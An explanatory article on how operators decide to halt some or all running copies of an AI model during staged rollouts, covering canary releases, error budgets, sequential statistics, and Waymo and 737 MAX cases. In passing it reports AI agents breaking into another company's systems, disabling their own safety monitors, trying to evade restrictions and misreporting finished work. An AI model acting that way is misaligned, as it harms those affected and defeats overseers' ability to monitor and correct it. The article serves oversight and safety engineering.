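# When to halt a fleet of AI model instances because some of them behave unsafely

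## Model copies, staged rollouts and the decision to stop

A company that offers an AI model usually runs thousands of copies at once, each on a different task. It introduces a new version gradually, moving a few copies over first and the rest later. Eventually some copies misbehave, and someone has to decide how much of the fleet to stop.

In a hypothetical case, an operator has 20,000 copies of a model doing office and coding work, and 1,000 of them have moved to a new version. Three of those 1,000 have done something their instructions forbid, and another 4,000 copies are due to move over this afternoon. The engineer on duty could stop the three and continue the release, pause the release at 1,000 copies, stop all 1,000, or put every copy back on the old version. The 0.3% rate leaves out most of what the engineer needs to know, above all whether the other 997 would do the same thing in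 the same position.

### What the copies have in common and where they differ

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. The context is the model's current input, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has opened. A fleet is all the instances that one operator runs at the same time.

It is not obvious where one instance ends and the next begins. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on which part of a language model might count as an individual, describes the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between physical and virtual instances. A physical instance is a piece of hardware that runs the model over some period. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. Several machines can serve one conversation in turn, so a task may continue on another machine after an operator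 switches one off. To stop the task, the operator has to stop the virtual instance. The same difficulty arises in law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with liability, treats it as an unsolved question whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen.

Instances of one version have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. The operator usually also gives them the same system prompt (standing instructions that come before any task) and the same tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Many also have access to shared state, which is anything outside the weights that several instances can read or change, such as memory, files, caches, credentials and messages. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, describes an agent's configuration as its model,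 prompts, memory, tools, the software that organises its work and the constraints on it. Changing any of these other than the model can change what the agent does without changing the weights. So if the three failing copies have something in common, it may well be a faulty tool that only forty instances use.

Instances of the same model can behave differently because of their tasks, their contexts and chance. A language model chooses each next piece of text partly at random, which is called sampling, so two instances can respond differently to the same request. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) presents a framework for populations of small models in which the weights fix a distribution over behaviours. It divides an instance's error into a systematic component, which every copy shares, and a random component, which is specific to a single run. The paper compares the copies to voltmeters of the same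 design. Averaging many readings cancels the random noise, but if the factory calibrated the meters wrongly, they all remain wrong by the same amount.

Several instances can fail in the same way without any contact between them because a common cause, such as a shared fault or trigger, affects them all. A failure can also spread from one instance to another through shared state. Three unsafe acts in one afternoon can look identical from the outside in either case.

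### How a staged rollout works

In a staged rollout, the operator releases a version to a growing share of the fleet and checks it before each increase. The practice comes from ordinary software. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, defines the first step as deploying a change to part of the service for a limited time and then evaluating it. The part that receives the change is called the canary, and the rest is the control.

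In a typical staged rollout for AI agents, the developer stops changing the new version and tests it offline. If it passes, the operator moves a small share of instances to it and gives them real work. This is the canary stage, and *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) puts the share at 1–5%. The operator watches those instances for a set time and compares them with the instances on the old version. If they compare well, the operator raises the share and checks again, until the whole fleet has the new version. Lonkar would also limit which tools the canary can use, how many times it may use them, what kinds of data it may touch and how long it may run. For an agent that can alter records, he suggests that requiring human approval, or running the agent in the background without letting it act, may be better than letting it work live on a small share of requests.

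Releasing to a small canary group first limits the damage from a fault. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of requests, so giving it 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 1% instead of 20%. Because 1% across a whole service may look like ordinary noise, Google advises operators to record errors separately for the canary and the control. It also warns that the two groups often share data stores and other infrastructure, so a bad canary can damage the control too. If both get worse together, the comparison won't reveal the fault.

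Two further cautions in the Google chapter matter more for agents than for web pages. The canary stage should last at least as long as one unit of work, and an agent may work for hours before it reaches the step where it goes wrong. The arithmetic above also covers only availability. A footnote excludes incidents such as a data leak, which can't be undone by retrying the way a failed web request can. It is still rather unclear how well the method transfers from software to models. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that the research on canary releases measured engagement and system performance, and that its transfer to models whose incoming data keep changing has had little formal treatment.

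All of this depends on a monitor, the automated or human check that flags unsafe behaviour. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's documentation for developers, explains that a flag from its monitor means somebody should review what the agent did, and does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. The monitor can miss real problems and flag legitimate work. Because it runs alongside the agent, an action may be complete before the flag appears. In the invented case, the monitor most likely flagged some copies, and a person then confirmed that three of them had done something forbidden.

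### What the operator can do

The possible responses, from the narrowest upwards, are these:

- Stop one instance. OpenAI's monitor can do this to a single conversation in some kinds of deployment. OpenAI tells developers to send that conversation no further actions, keep the records and check what the agent has already changed.
- Freeze expansion. The instances on the new version keep working, but the next stage does not start. This buys time and costs little, though it does nothing about whatever the running instances do in the meantime.
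- Halt a group. A scoped halt stops only the instances that share a suspected cause, such as one tool or one kind of access. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then went through the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.
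- Halt the fleet. A fleet-wide halt stops every instance, whether or not it has failed.
- Roll back. The operator returns instances to an earlier version or configuration. A rollback can cover a few instances or all of them, and it lets work go on under the old version.

Lonkar points out that a rollback restores the configuration but cannot reverse actions the agents have taken in the world, such as payments. Lonkar adds that if the new version has written to persistent memory, the operator may also have to restore an earlier copy of that memory.

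The choice also depends on what the operator can tell apart. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The legal scholar Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. That withdrawal did not require any instance to fail, but an operator who wants to stop only some instances also has to tell them apart. To stop only those that used a certain tool, the operator must have been recording which instances used it since before the trouble started. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that every trace identify the version of the model, prompt, tool software and policy behind it.

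### Three things called "unsafe behaviour"

So far, "something forbidden" could have meant any behaviour. In practice, people use "unsafe behaviour" to mean at least three different things, which require different responses.

The most common kind of unsafe behavior is the minor error, such as an agent overstating how sure it is or reporting a task as finished when a small part is missing. The second kind is the rare severe act, such as deleting a customer's data without asking. The third is an act that matters mainly as a sign of how the model will behave elsewhere. For example, an agent that tries to get around a restriction and fails has harmed nobody, but its operator has learned something that may apply to every instance with those weights.

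OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives one example of how often a model misbehaves at different levels of severity. OpenAI re-ran 54,218 of its own past coding tasks in simulation and had a monitor grade the new model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 is behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. The monitor flagged 13.62% of tasks at level 1 or 2, 34 tasks (0.063%) at level 3, and none at level 4. These are a monitor's judgements on simulated tasks at one company, and OpenAI does not present them as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

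The new model produced about 7,400 minor flags and 34 severe ones. If it had produced 73 severe flags, as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did on the same tasks, the total would have risen by about half a percent, and nobody watching the total would have noticed that severe acts had more than doubled. The total counts every failure equally, so it mostly reflects the most common kind. Operators should count severe acts separately, but these are so rare that a small test can easily miss them. At a rate of 0.063%, and if tasks fail independently, a canary stage of 1,000 tasks has about a 53% chance of passing without one severe flag.

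A count of failures also doesn't show how they are related. Lonkar warns that several test cases from one user's session are not independent evidence. Likewise, failures in three instances that read the same corrupted file are closer to one failure seen three times. Tendencies are even harder to count because behaviour alone may not reveal them. *How to Count AIs* points out that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Even an accurate count of incidents can leave their cause unclear. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had two such incidents in October 2026 and could not yet determine whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

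### The parts of a stop rule

The operator sets a stop rule in advance, specifying which observations trigger which halt, because an operator who waits for trouble will have to decide under pressure, with a release schedule to keep. Under one hypothetical rule, if reviewers confirm two unapproved deletions within 24 hours, the safety engineer on duty stops every instance of the new version, and none restarts until a corrected version has passed the offline tests.

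That sentence has six parts. The event counted is a confirmed, unapproved deletion; counting raw flags would be faster but would include false alarms. The threshold is two. The time window is 24 hours, which has to suit the length of the stage. Google describes a canary stage that lasts 30 minutes but in which the operator watches errors per hour, so errors from before the release count against the new version. The scope of the halt is every instance of the new version, the safety engineer makes the decision, and restarting requires a corrected version that passes the tests.

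OpenAI published a rule of this kind in August 2026 for training and testing its more capable models. A single likely violation of a critical security boundary causes the monitoring system to page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The 30 minutes are a deadline for the decision, not a period for counting failures. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. As announced, it includes no condition for restarting.

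Such gaps are common. Perez argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice, that a stop button is only equipment for it, and that someone must decide who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained when operation may resume. Lonkar calls for similar clarity within a single release, saying the canary stage needs "an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop".

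### Three views on how much to stop

People who agree on all of the above can still write very different stop rules.

One view is that the operator should continue the rollout as long as the share or number of failing instances stays below a low threshold, because any large fleet will produce some failures and stopping every instance each time would make the fleet useless.

Another view is that one serious failure should halt every instance. The other instances run on the same weights, so until someone explains the failure, the operator should assume that any of them could repeat it.

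The third is that the operator should find the cause the failing instances share, such as a version, a tool or a file, and stop every instance that shares it, including those that have not failed yet.

These views differ on three questions of fact. The first is to what extent copies with the same weights fail together, which determines how much one failure reveals about the rest of the fleet. The second is how failures spread through shared state, since an instance that has behaved well so far may be about to read what a failing one wrote. The third is whether a halt comes soon enough to prevent harm, and how much the halt itself harms people who were relying on the stopped instances.

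## The case for tolerating a small fraction of failing instances

Any large system fails some of the time. In a hypothetical fleet of 20,000 instances that each finish ten tasks a day, a failure rate of one task in 10,000 would produce about 20 failures every day. Stopping the fleet for each failure would keep it stopped. People who would tolerate a small fraction of failures therefore compare the new version's failure rate with a limit, which they either set before the release or take from the previous version's rate. If the new version stays under the limit, they stop the instances that failed, find out what happened and continue the rollout.

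Under this approach, the engineer who found that three of 1,000 instances had each committed a forbidden act would stop those three and then decide whether 0.3% is too high. That depends on how the operator chose the limit and how accurately the rate can be estimated from 1,000 instances.

### Error budgets and staged releases

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its large services running, worked out a formal way of tolerating failure. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of their book on site reliability engineering, rejects perfect reliability as a goal. One step up in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before it, and users often can't notice the difference because their phone or network fails more often than the service does.

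Google's alternative is the error budget. Product managers set a target, for example that 99.99% of requests succeed, and the remaining 0.01% is the budget. With that target, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them. A monitoring system counts the failures, and developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, releases stop while engineers make the service more reliable.

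Google adopted error budgets, which limit how much a service may fail, partly to settle arguments between its developers and its reliability engineers. It judges developers largely on how fast they release new features and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails, so the two groups tend to disagree about when a release is safe. Without an agreed limit, the outcome may depend on who negotiates better. A budget also gives developers a reason to slow down on their own when they have nearly used it up. Google adds that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

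*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a complete rule of this kind for an imaginary game service. With a 99.9% target and a million requests in four weeks, the budget is 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds it, the team halts all changes and releases except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs. The team must also investigate any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, even if total errors are still within the budget.

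When a service uses up its error budget, its team stops releasing changes but keeps the service running. The equivalent for a fleet of instances is to stop expanding it, and the operator would need a separate rule for stopping instances already at work. Google also lets a team loosen its target if it is having trouble launching new features. That is a reasonable business decision when the result is a slower web page, but an operator who did the same with forbidden acts would be setting the safety limit to suit the release schedule.

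Canary releases fit the same approach, because a fault that reaches little of the traffic uses little of the budget. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so limiting how much traffic a faulty change reaches saves the most budget. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* cites Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on the traffic app's services.

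The usual example of why updates should be staged is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty configuration update to Windows computers running its software without first trying it on a small group of customers. Computers that received the update crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company later promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a canary.

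A canary stage would almost certainly have caught that fault, because the crashes were immediate and obvious and would have exceeded any sensible limit within minutes. An agent that deletes the wrong records once in a thousand tasks is much harder to catch, and the operator needs some statistics to interpret a canary stage in which no failures appear.

### What clean runs can show

Suppose each run of a version fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. A clean result is good evidence against any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n clean runs, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

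300 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is under 1%. In a fleet of 20,000 instances with one task each, a rate just under 1% means almost 200 failures. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good versions. If the operator considers a 0.1% failure rate acceptable, a version with exactly that rate still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. A version with half that rate has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. According to Google, criteria this strict produce false alarms, and operators who get too many from a canary check may ignore it or switch it off.

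### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for inspecting military goods that usually needs fewer tests than fixing the number in advance. After each run, the operator can pass the version, halt it, or keep collecting results at the present stage.

The operator first chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, say 0.1% and 1%. The operator also chooses the test's error rates, say a 5% chance of halting an acceptable version and a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable one. The test then tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the results so far would be at a failure rate of 1% than at 0.1%.

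The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, which is 10. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. After f failures and c clean runs, it is

10^f × (0.99/0.999)^c

The permitted error rates set Wald's limits. The operator halts the version if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and passes it if the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each failure adds 2.303 to a running total, each clean run subtracts 0.00905, and the limits become +2.944 and −2.944. A version with no failures passes after 326 clean runs, because 2.944/0.00905 is just over 325. The other entries are calculated from the same running total.

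| Failures so far | Halt if the latest failure comes with at most | Pass once clean runs reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no halt possible | 326 |
| 1 | no halt possible | 580 |
| 2 | 183 clean runs | 835 |
| 3 | 437 clean runs | 1,089 |

A single failure never halts the version, because it multiplies the ratio by 10 and the limit is 19. It delays approval, because the operator needs about 254 more clean runs to offset it. A second failure halts the version if there have been 183 or fewer clean runs by then. The chance of being halted this way is about 55% for a version with a true failure rate of 1% and about 1.5% for one with a true failure rate of 0.1%.

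Wald's limits are approximations. Adding up the probabilities of the possible sequences of results gives this plan about a 2% chance of halting a version whose true failure rate is 0.1%, and about a 5% chance of passing one whose true rate is 1%. Versions with rates in between can take a long time to test. If a version fails about once in 255 runs, the likelihood ratio hardly changes on average, so the operator should also decide in advance what to do if the test is undecided at the end of the stage.

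In the invented case, suppose each of the 1,000 instances has finished one task, with three failures and 997 clean runs. Unless the failures came early enough to halt the version, the ratio is about 0.12, which is too inconclusive to decide either way. The engineer would need 92 more clean runs before moving the next 4,000 instances. Even someone who accepts a small failure rate would therefore postpone the afternoon's expansion, though probably not for long.

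The operator can't get the same result by computing an ordinary 95% confidence interval every hour and stopping when it looks good or bad, because each extra look increases the risk of a misleading answer. Lonkar makes this point about canary stages for agents and recommends either a method designed for repeated checks (Wald's test is one) or fixed operational limits.

A new version can look worse than the old one by chance. If the old version fails in 0.1% of tasks (again an illustration), 1,000 tasks would produce one failure on average, but three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Three failures are therefore a reason to look closer, but only weak evidence that the new version is worse. Small losses can also accumulate across releases. If each release may be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, ten releases can add a full point to the failure rate without any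 of them breaking the rule. Lonkar proposes comparing every release with a fixed reference version. When the operator eventually replaces the reference, a separate test compares the new one with the old, and the operator records the running total of permitted losses.

### Current practice

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring can stop one conversation at a time. OpenAI tells the developer not to retry the stopped conversation's work automatically, but doesn't tell the developer to stop the others, which implies that they continue. OpenAI offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so the user may lose that task if the alarm was false.

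The monitor can stop a conversation only if the developer's setup lets it link later requests to that conversation. It can only send alerts for other requests on the same interface, and it does not cover requests through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. OpenAI warns that an alert marked as paused does not confirm that the work has stopped. The monitor gives developers a way to stop failing instances, but the case for tolerance also requires a limit on the overall failure rate. The documentation sets no number of flagged conversations at which a developer should stop the rest, so developers have to add that limit themselves.

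Lonkar's paper proposes such a limit for changes that agents suggest to their own prompts, memory or tools. The operator adopts a change permanently only if it meets preset criteria during a canary stage. These may include the rates of tool errors and policy violations, and how often the agent has to call in a person. The agent may not change itself during this stage, so that the operator observes the same version that passed the tests. Lonkar has tried the proposal's statistics only on synthetic data.

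Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, also have the operator declare a ceiling on harm and a minimum success rate before changing an agent. They studied two stricter safety gates, which are checks that refuse risky actions and let the agent try something else. A log of 7,200 past episodes could not show whether either gate met the limits, because it contained no refusals and so no evidence of what the agent would do after one. Rerunning only the episodes that each gate would have blocked led to the same decisions as live tests and took about half as many calls to the agent. An operator may therefore need fewer new runs than the tables suggest, provided someone saved the right records.

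### Waymo's recalls

Outside language models, Waymo's robotaxis provide a detailed public record of a fleet in which many vehicles run the same driving software and a few of them fail. Waymo's recalls have usually been software updates, sometimes ones the cars already had, rather than withdrawals from service.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists 16 collisions between Waymo cars and gates, chains or similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo had updated the whole fleet by the end of December 2024 and filed the recall of 1,212 cars in May 2025. The report records no pause in service.

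Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 is the closest match to the tolerant view. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers noticed that the rate of these events had risen, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided to recall 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of no collisions. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites an ABC News report that the recall would not take cars off the road.

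In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer defends the company with an overall rate, saying its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. The school district in Austin, Texas, cited 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025), the regulator's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so or planned to.

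The fix may not have worked. In November 2026 The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the regulator was investigating whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is looking into an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 and similar ones. Waymo had found a cause, prepared a fix and kept the cars running. That is reasonable if the fix works, but the cars continued to pass school buses.

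Waymo restricted its cars more readily in 2026, after a single empty car drove into a flooded section of road on 20 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company barred its cars that same day from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 cars. Transport Topics reported that Waymo also suspended its service in the city where this happened, then resumed driving there without customers. A threshold that tolerated a small fraction of failing cars would not have required any of these measures after one event.

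Waymo's restrictions on freeway driving lasted longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company restricted freeway driving again. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, after starting to install new software. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* reports the company's statement that it kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets in the meantime.

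In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that 4,488 cars were under recall that month, the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals.

Waymo's cars kept driving during the recalls, although in 2026 some roads, times or places were off limits. None of the recalls took the entire fleet off the road, unlike the 2023 suspension of Waymo's competitor Cruise. Waymo's record supports continuing a service while the operator repairs a fault. It gives less support to stopping only the cars that have failed, because each freeway or flood restriction also applied to cars that had not failed.

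### What the calculations assume

The statistics above assume that runs are independent. If one trigger can make many instances fail together, 300 clean runs may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent runs. Zhao and colleagues also assume independence when they calculate how many reruns a decision needs, and they treat agents that share memory or tools as a separate problem.

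A reliable monitor matters just as much, because a run counts as "clean" whenever it has no confirmed flag. If the monitor catches only half of all failures, 300 clean runs show a failure rate under 2%, not 1%. Under the Wald plan above, a version with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass about 38% of the time instead of 5%. More runs don't correct this. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed changes, about half of them harmful, with an evaluator that consistently scored the changes too favourably. At the largest bias tested, a procedure that used the evaluator's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the 3,000 series, whether each test used 5,000 examples or 80,000. Checking the evaluator against a trusted reference removed these errors, but with 5,000 examples the corrected procedure also rejected about a third of the good changes.

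Tolerance also makes sense only if the harm from each failure is limited and somebody can repair it. If 200 incomplete reports each take ten minutes to fix, the repairs take about 33 hours, which an operator can weigh against the value of the service. But the records may not show how much harm an instance did before the operator stopped it. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, logs without the timing of each harm did not show whether the harm came before or after a stop, and this raised the highest rate of harm that the operator had to allow for by as much as 2.5 times.

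Finally, the canary's work has to resemble the work that comes later. Google notes that some faults appear only under heavy load and that a handful of requests can't represent a service with varied uses. The Waymo fault required a stopped school bus, so a canary stage with few school buses on its routes could have missed it. For agents, the tools and permissions matter too. Limiting the canary to reading files is a sensible precaution, but it shows the operator very little about what the agent will do with permission to delete them. Agents may also behave differently if they know about the safeguards. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent about the gate, their predictions for live runs were wrong.

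### Separate limits for severe acts

Even if all of these assumptions hold, some acts are too harmful to tolerate even at a low rate. An operator that runs 200,000 tasks a day and tolerates a failure rate of 0.1% is accepting 200 failures a day. Users may not mind much if these are unfinished summaries, but nobody would accept 200 deleted customer databases.

Defenders of tolerance reply that the operator should count minor faults separately from serious ones. Google gives the example of an application that stores people's contacts. Engineers fix the fault while the service runs if profile pictures sometimes fail to load, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down if the application shows one user's private contacts to another. Lonkar similarly makes some checks on an agent mandatory, such as those on tool permissions, access to data and human approval. A good average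 score elsewhere cannot make up for failing one of them.

An operator might therefore allow minor errors in 1% of tasks, serious but reversible ones in 0.1%, and no confirmed irreversible acts (the percentages are illustrative). OpenAI already varies its response by risk. Its monitor for developers stops individual conversations, while its August 2026 rule for training and testing can require a pause after one likely violation.

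Separate limits answer much of the objection, but stricter limits take many more runs to check. If the acceptable rate is 0.01% and the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, Wald's test needs 3,270 clean runs to pass a version. Dividing both rates by ten again raises that to about 32,700. A canary stage of 1,000 tasks can't establish rates this low, so the only practical rule for the worst acts may be to halt after one confirmed case. Defenders of tolerance would then act at the same point as people who would halt everything after one serious failure, but the two sides would still disagree about which acts count as severe and how many instances to stop.

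Deciding which failures to tolerate is hard. An operator who grades failures only by the damage they cause would record an instance's unsuccessful attempt to get around a restriction as a minor error and continue the rollout.

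## The case for halting the whole fleet after one serious failure

People who favour a fleet-wide halt would treat that unsuccessful attempt as a warning about every other instance, even though it did no damage. Their argument has four premises:

- All instances of a version have the same weights.
- A severe act by one instance is therefore evidence about what the others would do.
- The harm from another such act may be irreversible.
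- An operator can usually reverse a pause.

If all four are true, an operator who waits for a second failure risks a permanent loss to avoid a temporary one. It would be better to stop every instance at once and restart them only after someone has explained the failure and fixed it.

### How well the premises hold

Instances of one version have the same weights, but a fleet in the middle of a rollout runs two versions. In the invented case, 19,000 of the 20,000 instances still run the old one. A failure in the new version is direct evidence only about the 1,000 instances that run it. Halting the other 19,000 requires another reason, such as a suspicion that the developers trained both versions on the same faulty data.

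Adding more copies doesn't average out an error that all of them share, as with the wrongly calibrated voltmeters in *Cognitive Cells*. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) finds the same for the cost of a bad update to a fleet of coding agents. This result applies only to shared faults, and an operator looking at a single failure doesn't yet know whether a shared fault caused it.

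When developers explain severe acts, they often cite the task as well as the model. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incidents, only one of which happened in deployment. OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to impossible tasks in the evaluation, the models' persistence over long tasks and the messages they sent each other. In a report on a training run, it also blamed tasks that were impossible because files were missing. The UK AI Security Institute described runs in which a faulty prompt led the agent to treat a solvable task as impossible.

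An instance that behaved unsafely when its task couldn't be solved might never have done so with a solvable one. But agents working in a company will also come across missing files and badly written instructions, and most people would want them to report the problem and stop. One severe act is therefore evidence about what the other copies would do in a similar situation. The evidence is stronger if copies in the same situation often act alike, which researchers can measure.

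The premise that the harm is irreversible is true of only some severe acts, so a stop rule has to specify which ones. An operator with a good backup can restore deleted files, but nobody can recall private records once strangers have copied them.

Pauses are often reversible. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, trained a classifier to block the known way around their safeguards, and had restored access worldwide by 1 July, less than three weeks after the withdrawal. But Perez also describes a halt with lasting effects. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, criticising the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, and the government issued another order with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies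 later went bankrupt.

Stopping can also be dangerous. In 2013 a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Firefighters dealing with a small fire shut the engine down, following the railway's instructions. The brakes lost air pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Similarly, a halt could stop an AI agent halfway through moving a customer's records from one system to another. An operator planning a fleet-wide halt needs to know what state the halt will leave the work in.

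### How much one failure can show

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far one failure should change the operator's opinion of a version:

odds after the failure = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio works as in Wald's test, but here it compares a bad version with a good one.

Suppose a good version commits a severe act once in a million runs and a bad one once in a thousand. Before release, the operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the new version is bad, which is odds of 1 to 19. Exactly one severe act occurs in the first 1,000 runs.

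The probability of exactly one serious failure is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^999, or about 0.368, for a bad version and 1,000 × 0.000001 × 0.999999^999, or about 0.001, for a good one. Exactly one failure is therefore about 368 times as likely with a bad version. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 19 by 368 gives odds of roughly 19 to 1, so the chance that the version is bad rises from 5% to about 95%.

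This depends heavily on how rarely a good version fails. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only that rate.

| A good version fails once in | Chance the version is bad after exactly one failure in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 runs | 95% |
| 100,000 runs | 66% |
| 10,000 runs | 18% |
| 2,000 runs | 6% |

One failure is strong evidence of a bad version only if good versions almost never fail in that way. If a good version fails once in 2,000 runs, the operator learns almost nothing from one failure. The conclusion also depends on how likely a bad version seemed before release. An operator who put that chance at only 1% should raise it to about 79% after the failure, instead of 95%.

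The number of clean runs matters as much. If the failure is the only one in 10,000 runs, the chance that the version is bad falls to about 0.2%, because a bad version would probably have failed about ten times by then. The argument for halting after one failure is therefore strongest in the canary stage, when few runs have finished. But the calculation allows for only two kinds of version. After one failure in 10,000 runs, a sensible operator would suspect that the version falls somewhere in between, and such a version could still do a great deal of harm across a large fleet.

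A halt may also be right when the chance that the fleet is running the bad version is well below half. In the 18% row, the operator can't tell which version is running. But in a fleet that does a million runs a day, the bad version would commit about 1,000 severe acts daily, and the good version would still commit about 100. If the acts are bad enough, the operator should halt the fleet whichever version it is running.

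### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators and companies have halted whole fleets before, but rarely because of one failure alone. Waiting for a second failure led to the most deaths in the case of the 737 MAX.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assessed the risk a week later and concluded that it had to act urgently. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive requiring pilots to follow a revised procedure if the system that trims the aircraft's nose up or down malfunctioned (FAA, 2020). Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX, and on 10 March 2019 one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

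Airlines had 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in service worldwide. China grounded its own on 11 March, and European and other regulators followed on 12 March. That day, the head of the FAA announced that the agency had no basis for grounding the aircraft, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Wreckage and satellite data then pointed to similarities between the two crashes, and the FAA ordered a grounding on 13 March. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites the possibility of a shared cause, which investigators had not yet established. It let aircraft already in the air complete their flights, so the halt did not create a new danger.

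The regulators disagreed about how much evidence a halt requires. According to Shepardson, a later report by the US transport department's inspector general found that FAA officials were frustrated that other countries had grounded the aircraft before any data linked the crashes. Some FAA engineers had wanted to ground it sooner, but Flying reports that senior officials overruled them and waited for more detailed flight data. One engineer's draft analysis put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but Airlinerwatch (2023) quotes the inspector general as saying that the engineer never completed it and managers never reviewed it.

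The cause turned out to involve a design flaw in every Boeing 737 MAX. A flight-control function called MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had calibrated that sensor wrongly. That error was specific to one aircraft, but grounding only aircraft with known bad sensors would have left the rest of the fleet vulnerable if their sensors failed too. Similarly, an unusual input to one AI instance can expose a weakness in the weights that all the instances share.

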